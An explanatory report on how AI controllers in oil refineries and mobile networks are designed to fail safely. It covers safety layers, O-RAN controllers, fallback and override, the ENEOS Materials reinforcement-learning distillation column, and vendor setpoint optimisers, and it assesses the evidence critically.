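# Safe failure of AI controllers in refineries and telecom networks

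## How refineries and telecom networks are controlled and protected

An oil refinery separates crude oil and converts it into fuels in large units that run day and night, often at high temperature and pressure. A mobile network connects phones to one another and to the internet through thousands of base stations. Computers handle most of the minute-by-minute control in both. They adjust refinery valves to keep temperatures, flows and pressures near their targets, and they allocate the network's radio capacity, pass phones from one base station to the next and redirect traffic when equipment fails.

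Engineers have long used fixed rules and formulas to automate the control of refineries and telecom networks. Some companies now use AI controllers for parts of this work. These are machine-learning systems whose output changes a physical process or a network, directly or through another controller. A learned model can make errors nobody anticipated, and it can lose accuracy as the process or its data changes, which engineers call drift. Designing such a system to fail safely means planning for another device or a person to limit the damage when its output is wrong.

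There is little evidence on how well those plans work for AI. Most accounts of deployed AI controllers come from the companies that sell or run them, standards specify requirements for equipment but don't record how it performed, and much of the research is done in simulation. Accidents with conventional automation provide some evidence, because a missed alarm or a bypassed shutdown system does the same harm whether the original problem was caused by a person, a fixed program or a learned model. However, those accidents cannot show how often a learned model will make mistakes.

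### A disturbance in a refinery

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Vapour rises through the column, and a condenser at the top cools it back into liquid. If the flow of cooling water to the condenser drops, vapour builds up and the pressure rises.

A pressure sensor picks up the change first and sends its reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value) and opens a valve that lets some vapour out to the plant's gas system. This cycle of measuring and adjusting repeats as a feedback loop, which can act before anyone has found out about the cooling water. However, the loop depends entirely on the measurement. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, recommends measuring the dangerous condition as directly as possible.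 It gives the example of a stirred reactor, where measuring the shaft's torque will reveal the loss of the stirring blades but measuring its speed will not.

The loop runs inside the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also run the other ordinary loops and the operators' screens. Above the DCS, many refineries have advanced process control (APC), software that uses a model of the process to move many setpoints together. In this case, the APC might reduce both the feed to the column and the heat at its base, so that less vapour reaches the weak condenser. HSE notes that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. If the APC stops, the loops below it can keep holding their current setpoints.

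If the pressure still rises, the DCS sounds an alarm and an operator has to work out what is wrong and respond. HSE wants designers to assume that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. For a control system without a safety rating, a designer may claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The designer must also treat such a failure as a possible start of an accident, and may not count the control system as protection against one. If the control system and the operator fail independently, these figures imply that a dangerous control failure would get past a typical operator about once in 110 years at best. That assumption is optimistic, because the operator may be reading the screens of the system that has failed.

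The next layer is a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves and does not use those screens. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, an action engineers call a trip. Here, the trip would cut off the heat to the column. Emerson, which sells control and safety equipment, explains in *Applying tools to strengthen safety risk management* that each layer should disrupt production as little as it can, so the DCS deals with upsets and the SIS shuts production down only when the DCS cannot control them. HSE says valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, and warns against assuming that a valve designed to regulate flow can shut it off completely.

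The relief valve acts last. It opens mechanically at a set pressure, with no computer involved, and sends vapour to a safe place, such as a flare that burns it. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* lists utility failure, the cause in this example, among the ordinary reasons for excess pressure. Relief valves take from tenths of a second to more than a second to respond. They can also block or leak, so the guidance requires regular checks and forbids isolating a relief device from equipment in use.

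People can disable a spring-loaded relief valve, even though software cannot override it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident at a plant where staff had defeated several layers of protection. The pressure control was in manual mode, which let the operator raise the pressure. Someone had bypassed the high-pressure interlock, a device that should have prevented this. Staff had also disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after earlier openings. The material in the plant tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving, and personnel had come to treat the safeguards as obstacles to production. When part of the power supply tripped, the pressure rose, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Counting the layers on the design drawings would have greatly overestimated the plant's protection, because the habit of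 working around safeguards had removed three of them.

### A configuration change in a mobile network

A mobile network has layers too, but they exist more to divide the work than to prevent accidents. The core network checks who each subscriber is and routes calls and data. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and the equipment that coordinates them. A management system configures the equipment and watches for faults.

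The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, has written specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers, and the European standards body ETSI republishes them. O-RAN is a useful example because its specifications are public and explicitly provide for AI, though many networks use other designs. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) describes controllers that work at three speeds. Inside the management system, applications called rApps work on cycles longer than 1 second. A separate RAN intelligent controller (RIC) runs xApps, which act within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The base station's own functions can work faster than 10 milliseconds, such as when they choose which phone transmits next. To keep the system stable, the slower controllers must be much slower than the faster ones below them. Refinery engineers keep a similar difference in speed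 between an APC and the loops whose setpoints it moves, because a target that changes before the lower loop has settled can set both oscillating.

ETSI's *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025) describes how an rApp in the management system can adjust the capacity of a slice, a virtual share of the network that an operator reserves for one service or customer. The rApp monitors how much of its radio allocation the slice uses. It reduces the allocation when usage is low and increases it when usage is high and data speeds deteriorate. To make the change, it sets a new value for one parameter, the ratio of radio resources that the slice may take.

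That value travels from the management system to the base station without passing through the core. The core still has to recognise the slice and carry its traffic, and it has its own configuration, where a mistake can have much wider effects. Each base station depends on a signalling connection to the core. Under 3GPP's *Self-Configuration and Self-Optimisation*, part of the global mobile standard, the base station sets up that connection using an address from its configuration, and it may try a different address if the first attempt fails. Bad configuration in the core can defeat this precaution for every base station at once, and a single faulty change can cause a national outage, as one did at AT&T in February 2024.

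The operator could also steer the slice by sending the RIC a policy instead of changing the base station's settings. ETSI defines these policies as temporary and not critical to traffic. They take precedence over the configuration, but only within the limits the configuration sets, and they disappear when the RIC restarts. A policy is therefore a safer way to carry out an AI's decision than a stored configuration value, which stays in force until somebody changes it.

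Finally, the base station applies the new share, dividing its radio resources among phones many times a second. It can divide them without the RIC. Under ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024), which covers the link between the two, the base station is expected to keep providing service if the RIC or the link fails, though without some extra functions that only the RIC can supply. The 2026 architecture makes this a requirement.

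An xApp that keeps running but sends bad instructions is harder to handle than a RIC that goes silent, because the link stays healthy and the base station has no failure to react to. One RIC can control many base stations, while each base-station component connects to only one RIC. The blast radius of a bad xApp, meaning the devices and users its action could affect, may therefore be much larger than a single cell.

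### From prediction to direct control

Refineries and telecom networks can both use AI at several layers. The harm a wrong output can do depends less on the type of model than on what happens to the output next.

| Role of the AI | Refinery example | Mobile network example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Estimates when a pump will need repair | Forecasts the load on a cell |
| Advisory mode | Recommends a new column temperature, which an operator enters | Recommends a new share for a slice, which an engineer approves |
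| Setpoint changes in closed loop | Sends the new temperature to the DCS, whose loops move the valves | Changes the slice's share, and the base station schedules phones within it |
| Direct control | Moves the valve itself | Orders a phone to move to another cell |

In advisory mode a person carries out the AI's recommendation, while in closed loop the AI's output takes effect without human action. When the AI changes setpoints in closed loop, a conventional controller still operates the equipment and can reject a target outside its limits or approach it gradually. Under direct control, the AI operates the equipment without this intermediate controller. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has used a learning controller to control a distillation column directly.

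A model meant only for prediction can easily end up controlling a network by accident. The notes for the O-RAN Software Community's *E release*, a set of open-source network software, list xApps that forecast load, detect anomalies and predict the quality a user will experience. They also list a traffic-steering xApp that calls another xApp to hand a phone over to a different cell. A forecast on an engineer's screen is advice, but it becomes part of a control loop if it is fed to a program like the traffic-steering xApp, even though nobody has changed the model.

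The fullest official guidance on AI in industrial control systems comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, with agencies from five other countries. They sort established and potential uses by layer. Sensors and valves at the bottom supply training data. Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a safe state. Around the DCS, models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble and alert operators. Across the whole site, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models typically stay in the business systems above. The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

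Most of their examples are of AI making predictions and recommendations, so the guidance is more useful for learning what regulators are comfortable with than for surveying the most ambitious systems. HSE took a similar position much earlier, in undated guidance that still lists parts of the main international standard for electronic safety systems as drafts. That guidance says expert systems normally support operators, and it calls any learning system in direct control of a process "novel".

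An AI controller can affect safety even if it is kept out of the SIS. HSE points out that an ordinary control system can weaken protection by failing more often than the designers of the safety system expected. In an illustrative case, an SIS fails to act on one demand in a hundred. If the controller pushes the process to its trip limit once in ten years, the protection fails about once in a thousand years. If a worse controller does so every year, the protection fails about once in a hundred years, even though the SIS is unchanged. For an AI controller in a refinery, the number of trips and near-trips it causes is therefore at least as important as the energy it saves. I expect vendors to publish energy savings more readily than the number of trips and near-trips.

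Mobile networks rely more on checking the model before it runs. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) explain that O-RAN's rules forbid untrained xApps, and that every model has to pass offline training and validation before it enters the catalogue. This check tests each model only under the conditions that the testers thought of, and xApps that pass individually can still work against each other in a live network.

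### Redundancy, fallback, rollback and human override

Redundancy means having spare components so that a function survives when one of them fails. A refinery may fit three pressure sensors and trip when any two read too high, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a false trip nor prevent a necessary one. A base station with several addresses for the core network can still connect if one fails. Both arrangements protect against independent failures but do little against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several redundant components at once. HSE describes identical control processors that monitor each other as extremely vulnerable to common-cause failure. Two copies of one trained model have the same weakness because they will make the same mistake on the same input.

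Fallback is the simpler controller or manual procedure that takes over when the AI is off or its output is rejected. In a refinery, the DCS loops can return to setpoints that an operator chooses. In a network, the base station can return to its built-in methods when the RIC fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds for this switch in advance, such as a minimum level of AI performance. A watchdog timer triggers the fallback when an expected signal stops arriving, which detects an AI that has stopped altogether. Detecting wrong output that arrives on time requires another test, such as a limit on the values or a comparison with a second sensor. The agencies also warn that operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do it, which makes manual fallback less reliable.

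In a rollback, engineers restore an earlier configuration or state after a change goes wrong. The network operator in the slice example can restore the old share. A refinery can reload a saved copy of its control software and settings, if the copy is current and known to work. Reloading doesn't undo physical changes in the refinery process. A column that has overheated for twenty minutes stays hot after the old setpoint is restored, and the control loops need time to bring it back to the right temperature.

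Human override is a person's ability to stop the automation and take control in time. A refinery operator can put a loop in manual or press an emergency shutdown button, and a network engineer can disable an xApp. The main difficulty is acting in time. No person can approve each decision when an xApp makes one every 100 milliseconds, so people can only set its limits beforehand and switch it off afterwards. For plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

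Plant engineers also use "override" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean a bypass that stops a safety trip from acting. HSE expects sites to authorise, record, monitor and review every such bypass. The accident that AIChE described shows why the two senses should be kept distinct. The operator had full manual control of the pressure, and with the interlock bypassed, that control made the plant more dangerous.

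### Two kinds of safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault. The usual example in a refinery is a shutoff valve that air pressure holds open against a spring. If the air or the control signal fails, the spring closes the valve, so loss of power has the same effect as a deliberate trip. A fail-operational system instead keeps working after a fault, perhaps at lower quality, as a base station does when it loses its RIC.

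A process unit can often fail safe. Operators cut the heat, stop the feed and let the unit cool. But some chemical reactions produce their own heat and continue after the feed stops, so the safe state depends on emergency cooling or on injecting a substance that halts the reaction. HSE classes these measures as active rather than passive because they need electricity, water or air during the emergency. A plant that fails safe as a whole may therefore contain equipment that must keep working throughout the shutdown.

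Stopping and restarting also carry risks. Emerson's *Making refinery safety a top priority* reports that a typical refinery spends less than 10 percent of its time in startup and shutdown, but that 20 to 30 percent of process safety incidents occur in those periods. Even if the time were a full 10 percent, incidents would be roughly two to four times as frequent per hour as in steady running. Emerson sells equipment to prevent such incidents, so the figures deserve some caution, but a higher rate is plausible because temperatures and flows are changing, and automation tuned for steady operation may not suit those conditions. An AI controller that trips a unit unnecessarily therefore creates risk, even when every valve closes as it should.

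Switching everything off is rarely a safe state for a mobile network, because people could not call an ambulance. An operator can usually tolerate losing an xApp, and often a single cell if its neighbours cover the same area, but the network as a whole must be fail-operational. The designer of an AI controller for a network therefore has to ask what minimum service survives without the controller. In a refinery, the designer has to ask whether the unit can reach a safe shutdown from any condition the AI might drive it into.

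The industries also differ in what they can undo. Network engineers can restore yesterday's configuration, sometimes within minutes, so it is reasonable to let an AI try a change on a few cells and withdraw it if service gets worse. Withdrawing the change does not recover emergency calls that failed in the meantime. Refinery operators can restore a setpoint just as quickly, but they cannot undo the release and ignition of hydrocarbons. A refinery's protection therefore has to act before the release, while a network can rely more on detecting and reversing mistakes.

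## A reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a trained model to set the valves on a working distillation column, with no conventional control loop in between. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable hydrocarbon used to make synthetic rubber, so a release would be as serious as one at a refinery. Most of the column's safeguards were in place before the AI controller was installed.

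### Two valves and a variable heat supply

The column has to separate butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Boiler steam and waste heat from other processes both heat it. The waste heat is cheaper, but its supply varies. Kenji Hasegawa, a vice president of Yokogawa, the Japanese company that makes the plant's DCS, described the difficulty in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The aim was to use as much waste heat as possible while holding the column's liquid level steady, because an unstable level can spoil the product. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance.

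Operators had to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff said they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with APC. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk in which Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company had looked for this kind of task and did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked.

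The choice of task was probably itself a safeguard. If four adjustments an hour were usually enough to keep the column steady, its level must change fairly slowly, so an operator would normally have some minutes to notice and correct a bad valve position.

### How the algorithm learns to set a valve

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology introduced in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well.

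The patent on the method, *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), defines the state as a set of measurements, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, and an action as a setting for a device, such as how far to open a valve. The reward is a number that a preset formula calculates from the state. For the butadiene column, a sensible formula would give a high reward when the level is near its target and waste heat supplies much of the heating. The policy gives each possible action a probability in each state, and the controller learns by changing the policy to increase the total future reward.

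Engineers can also build safety into the reward. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the controller receives a penalty as it moves away from the desired result and towards a boundary. But a controller that maximises its total reward may incur a small penalty now to gain a larger reward later. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, limits the controller must never cross, as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. Engineers should therefore enforce any hard limits a plant needs outside the model.

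Early in training the program has tried few actions in few states, so its estimates of their value are poor. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis that developed the predecessor of FKDPP for robots, warned that scarce data can make the policy change too much between updates and produce dangerous actions on real equipment. The remedy came from *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), which charges the program for every departure from its previous policy. The program then maximises the expected value of

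$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left( r_t - \frac{1}{\eta} D_t \right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones, and a smaller $\eta$ makes any change more expensive. The best new policy under this rule multiplies the old probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the estimated long-run reward of taking that action, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

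Suppose a valve can open, hold or close, the old policy gives each option the same probability, and the estimated rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A program that chose the option with the highest estimate would always open the valve. With $\eta = 1$, the new probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\eta = 0.1$, they are 37%, 33% and 30%, so a mistaken estimate does little damage before the next batch of data can correct it. Cui tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that a small motor had to swing upright. On average over ten runs, the method with the penalty learned more stably than a standard alternative, which needed trials twice as long to reach the same score.

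This penalty limits how fast the policy changes during training, but it does not limit how far the policy can move the valves in operation.

The kernel function lets the program make estimates for states it has never sampled. It measures how similar a new state is to those already sampled, and the program bases its estimate on the similar ones. The program keeps only a subset of the samples to save computation. Storing estimates on a grid that covers every combination of measurements would soon become unmanageable. Cui's pendulum had two measurements with 11 points each and three possible actions, which made 363 combinations, but ten measurements at the same spacing would make about 78 billion. Because the kernel method relies on similar samples, its estimates are most reliable near conditions that occurred in training and least reliable in the unusual conditions where a plant most needs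 good control.

The word "factorial" refers to splitting up the actions. Four valves with five settings each have 625 joint settings, and a single program would have to compare them all. Matsubara and colleagues instead give each device its own agent, a separate learner, so that four agents compare five settings each, or 20 in total. With only two valves, as at Yokkaichi, the reduction is much smaller, from 25 settings to 10. Because the agents choose separately, two may react to the same fall in level and together overcorrect. The patent lets agents share measurements and read the settings of devices they do not control, which should reduce that risk but not remove it.

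### From simulator to closed loop

Yokogawa started the project in August 2020 with JSR, which owned the plant until its rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Before the project started, the algorithm had controlled water levels in a three-tank training rig and run a simulated plant, according to Yokogawa (2022), but it had never controlled a real column.

The team first built a simulator of the column and trained the model there, where mistakes could do no harm. Hasegawa said the training took about 30 trials. Engineers then checked the model against past operating data to see whether its control was stable and how it responded to problems. If they could not easily explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further.

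The old records show only how the column responded to the settings that operators chose. It might have responded differently if a model had chosen other settings. The simulator can estimate that response, but only as accurately as it represents the column.

In the next stage, the model ran in advisory mode on the real process for six months. Operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Engineers looked at whether the column stayed stable, the product met its specification and experienced operators were satisfied with the instructions. If the model made a recommendation every 15 minutes, day and night, the operators saw about 17,500 of them. The proportion they rejected would be very informative, because each rejection was either a model error that an operator caught or a good recommendation that an operator did not recognise. Neither company gives that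 figure in its accounts of the project.

Advisory mode also couldn't show how the column would respond to recommendations the operators disliked, because they filtered those out. Only closed-loop control could test that. Before that final stage, the plant's technical team confirmed that the model was correctly connected to the safety and alarm systems. The AI took control of the valves on 17 January 2022.

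Not all the coverage makes clear whether the model still learns while it runs. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) likens FKDPP to an engineer who is constantly learning. The companies' own accounts describe a more cautious approach, in which the team trains a model away from the plant, tests it and later replaces it with a newer version. This approach is safer, because six months of checks would mean little if the model kept changing afterwards.

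### Limits, alarms and the return to manual control

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained the model's output, and the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active. The DCS worked alongside the plant's emergency shutdown devices, which are reliable only if they are independent of the AI. Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to conventional operation.

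The companies have not said what the rule-based limits are. A rule might cap how far a valve can open or how much it can move in one step. These caps are simple and easy to test, but two valves can each be within their range while their combined settings are bad. The alarms and interlocks guard against this because they respond to the condition of the column, whatever the cause.

The fallback at this column is conventional operation, in which a person adjusts the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because no earlier automatic controller had managed them satisfactorily. Yokogawa says that freeing experienced operators from controlling the valves around the clock improves safety by preventing human error. But it also gives them less practice, a loss that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about, and may make the fallback worse each year. The companies do not mention regular practice in manual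 control in their accounts.

The operators considered using the stop button. A member of the production team recalled that, during the first 35 days, several of them rang his mobile phone to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls show that operators were watching closely and knew the AI could be stopped, but they also suggest that some felt they needed permission. Waiting for a phone call may do no harm on a slow column, but an override is weaker if operators don't feel free to use it until somebody answers the phone. The companies were also trying to complete at least 30 days of uninterrupted AI control, which gave everyone a reason to leave the AI on.

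Communication could also fail. The software agent exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a standard interface for industrial systems. If that link broke, the valves would stop receiving new settings. A watchdog could detect the lost connection and alert the operators. Yokogawa says only that the team planned its responses to AI malfunctions and set up a system for dealing with them.

The plant can also withdraw a bad update quickly by rolling back the model. Staff told Yokogawa that they were building a new version and could return to the current one if the new one did not work.

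### The first 35 days and the years after

The first closed-loop test ended on 21 February 2022, after 35 days (840 hours), because the plant was due to shut down for maintenance. Control Global reports that there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Yokogawa's original announcement was slightly more guarded, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required".

At one decision every 15 minutes, 840 hours contain 3,360 decisions, or 6,720 valve settings if each decision covered both valves. Operators worked at that interval, but the AI may have acted more often. The state of the column at each decision depended heavily on the decision before it, and all the decisions fell within five weeks of one winter, so they don't amount to 3,360 separate tests.

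The plant made no off-specification product during the 35-day test, but that might not have been unusual under the operators either. Hasegawa wrote that under manual control the plant had made good product most of the time, apart from occasional, brief upsets, and that the result of the test equalled average periods of normal operation. The test showed that the AI could do the operators' job for five weeks, which nobody had demonstrated before, but not that it did the job more safely.

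After the shutdown the test resumed and continued for most of a year. The outside temperature varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and Yokogawa (2023) reported stable levels, good product and no problems. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. Staff said the model kept the level within 5% of its target, and that they hoped to narrow this to about 2%.

The best-known result of that year is a 40% cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's steam use. If it were a quarter, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 10%. Gopalakrishnan said the customer calculated and approved the figure. That makes it somewhat more credible, since ENEOS Materials pays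 for the steam and has less reason than Yokogawa to exaggerate the saving. The announcement does not specify which period of manual operation the companies used for comparison, or whether they corrected for differences in weather and production.

The accounts also conflict over which model ran after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same AI model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and cites this as evidence of robustness. Yokogawa's later account says that a new version, with higher stability, began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The companies may regard both versions as one model, or the announcement may refer to a change that did not require the update. The difference matters for drift. If the model kept working without adjustment, it was robust to physical changes in the plant, which would suggest that another plant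 could leave its model alone. If engineers improved the model at the same time, the result is still encouraging, but as evidence that the maintenance team was doing its work.

Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had operated for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. This is the strongest claim in the record because it covers several winters and summers and a period after the novelty had worn off. But "model-related" may exclude a failed sensor that misled the AI or a broken data link, both of which the safeguards have to handle. Even if there were no failures at all, four years of operation on one column can set only a loose limit on how often such a controller fails.

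### How far the evidence goes

Every performance figure comes from ENEOS Materials, which runs the column, or from Yokogawa, which sells the algorithm. The trade press has mostly repeated their claims. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the 2026 talk, and Chemical Processing's two pieces are one by a Yokogawa executive and an interview with a Yokogawa consultant. European Rubber Journal's *Autonomous control enhances plant operation, quality, safety and environmental performance* attributes the claim of a world first to the companies. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute praised the results in both of Yokogawa's announcements, but he is an inventor on the patent.

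In the peer-reviewed paper *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP, with a faster approximation of the kernel, on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The test is demanding because a disturbance in one part of the plant can return through another. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), which used a model of the same process, describes eight sections with recycling loops for two of the raw materials. Zhu and colleagues found that their method learned a stable policy and performed about as well as advanced model-based control. They called the work a first step towards controlling real plants.

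*Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) returned to the vinyl acetate process to make learning less sensitive to badly chosen parameters. This suggests that earlier versions needed careful tuning, which the figure of 30 trials does not reflect. Both papers share authors with the patent. An outside survey, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), cites the group's vinyl acetate work among other applications of reinforcement learning but does not replicate it. No independent audit or peer-reviewed study of the butadiene column itself appears to be public.

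Manual control was a fair baseline for ENEOS Materials because the plant was already using it. However, the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning was necessary, since the plant's earlier attempts with advanced process control may have failed for reasons that a newer conventional design could overcome. A stronger trial would have alternated weeks of AI control with weeks of the best available alternative, so that weather and feed affected both about equally.

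The most important missing safety figures are how often the rule-based limits blocked the AI's output, how often alarms sounded and interlocks acted, and whether those rates rose or fell after the AI took over. A controller could run for 35 days without a manual takeover and make only good product whether it never output a forbidden valve setting or output one every day and was blocked by a limit each time. Another plant could copy the first kind of controller with some confidence, but copying the second kind with slightly wider limits might lead to an accident.

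## Neural-network optimisers that change setpoints in refineries

The neural-network optimisers that vendors sell to refineries usually choose new setpoints every few minutes for the APC or DCS to carry out, whereas the learned model at ENEOS Materials sets two valves directly. The conventional equipment between the optimiser and the valves can reject a bad setpoint or slow the move to it, but only if engineers have configured it to do so.

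### A debutaniser in Utah

Big West Oil's refinery in North Salt Lake City can process 36,000 barrels of crude a day. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025), an article in the trade magazine Petroleum Technology Quarterly (PTQ), describes how the company installed optimisers from Imubit, a software company. Travis Legrande works for the refinery and Mitchell McCloud for Imubit, so the refiner publicly supports the results, but the vendor helped to write them up.

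The first optimiser controls a debutaniser, a distillation column that splits part of the output of the refinery's catalytic cracker into gasoline and a lighter stream. The column was too small for its job and often flooded. In a flooded column, rising vapour holds up the liquid that should run down, and the products no longer separate cleanly. Operators ran the column cautiously to avoid flooding, and results varied between operators. The column often limited what the cracker could do.

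Imubit started with inferentials, which continuously estimate properties that the plant measures only occasionally. For example, a laboratory may test gasoline's vapour pressure twice a day, while an inferential estimates it continuously from temperatures, pressures and flows. Imubit then trained a neural network on the plant's historical data to simulate how the column responds. It used that simulator to train a reinforcement-learning controller, over hundreds of thousands of runs, to adjust the heat supplied at the base of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top, both within limits set by the controller's users.

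According to PTQ (2025), one copy of the trained controller runs at the refinery, connected to the advanced process control system or the distributed control system. A second copy runs in the cloud, where engineers and operators can test scenarios. The refinery's copy is isolated from the cloud, so these tests cannot affect the plant.

Big West first had to change how it stored its data, because compression had removed detail that the network needed. Legrande and McCloud also warn that a model cannot fully learn how a process behaves if its setpoints rarely move. The controller inherits any such gap because it trains only in the simulator. A program that searches for the highest score can also settle on conditions where the simulator overestimates profit, since the error looks like a good strategy. Big West's records probably contained many examples of flooding but far fewer of rare upsets,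 such as a loss of cooling at full load.

According to the article, the column's throughput rose by 2% and its operation improved within a day or two. A second optimiser controls a column that removes light material from diesel. The diesel specification sets a minimum flash point, the temperature at which the fuel gives off enough vapour to ignite. Big West used to keep the flash point 5 to 10°F above that minimum, and the optimiser let it reduce this margin by about 4 to 5°F.

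Both gains depended on running closer to a limit. If the inferential overestimates the flash point by 6°F, a 10°F margin still keeps the diesel within specification, but a 5°F margin does not. The wider margin protected the refinery against all kinds of error, including errors in the new model.

Buenemann (2025), who works in marketing at Imubit, described a very similar case at an unnamed small US refiner, where the margin fell from 5°F to 3°F and diesel recovery rose by 0.4%. If the refiner is Big West, the two accounts give different figures for the original margin and the reduction, though they may cover different periods. The PTQ article does not give the comparison period or how often operators switched the optimisers off.

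### Confirmation from refiners and outsiders

Imubit claims more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide. Imubit's *Customers and results* names catalytic crackers at two European refiners, MOL and Preem, but gives only aims for those units, not performance figures. Most of its refinery results are anonymous. In one, the optimiser adjusts the feed and the reactor temperatures every 10 minutes on a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks up heavy oil under hydrogen pressure. A bad setpoint there could matter far more than one on a diesel column, because hydrocracking releases heat.

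Another vendor, oPRO.ai, has published more engineering detail. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner described two optimisers on parallel sets of distillation columns at an unnamed refinery. One had run in closed loop for over two years. It executed every minute and moved 10 variables to control 25 others. The company says it raised throughput by 4%.

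The strongest statement from a refiner comes from the Japanese company ENEOS (2024), which announced that an AI system had been running a crude distillation unit continuously at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS says the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation, even when the refinery switches from one crude to another, which is a hard test. ENEOS (2023) had already reported continuous AI operation of a butadiene extraction unit there. Both are separate from the Yokogawa controller at ENEOS Materials.

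ENEOS developed the system with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, and plans to sell it to others, so ENEOS also has a commercial interest. Its announcement does not include how many times operators intervened.

AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, has published a white paper on the subject, *Maintenance and Adoption in AI Based APC*. According to the paper's description, AI needs new requirements before plants can adopt it confidently in a safety-critical setting. But an Imubit employee co-wrote the paper with an AFPM committee, as Buenemann notes in *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*. No independent measurement of how any of these optimisers performs appears to be public.

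### One setpoint change through the safeguards

Suppose an optimiser outputs a new setpoint that would raise the temperature at the base of a debutaniser from 150°C to 156°C. The numbers are invented, but the safeguards in this example are standard in process control.

The software should first check the measurements behind the decision. Before training, Linares and Spinner check historical data for values out of range, readings that have stopped updating, gaps, and instruments stuck at the end of their scale. A live optimiser needs the same checks on every cycle. These checks will miss a thermometer that has slowly drifted 3°C too low, because its readings still look normal. Finding that error requires comparing the readings with another instrument or with a calculation of the column's heat balance. McKinsey's *AI: The next frontier of performance in industrial processing plants* found that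 many plants lack a systematic way of maintaining the quality of critical measurements.

The DCS next applies the upper and lower bounds. If engineers have set a range of 140°C to 154°C, it cuts the request to 154°C. Linares and Spinner's optimiser also subtracts a penalty from its score when a candidate setpoint would break a constraint but, as at ENEOS Materials, a penalty does not replace a hard limit. That limit is better set in the DCS than in the optimiser's own software, where one programming error could disable both the model and its limits.

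A rate limit then spreads the change over time. At 0.5°C a minute, the move from 150°C to 154°C takes eight minutes, which gives the lower loops time to settle and an operator time to object. Linares and Spinner agree on a maximum step with the plant's control engineers. Using the same rate limit in both directions may be a mistake, because it would slow a move away from flooding as well as a risky increase. Engineers can allow faster movement in the safer direction.

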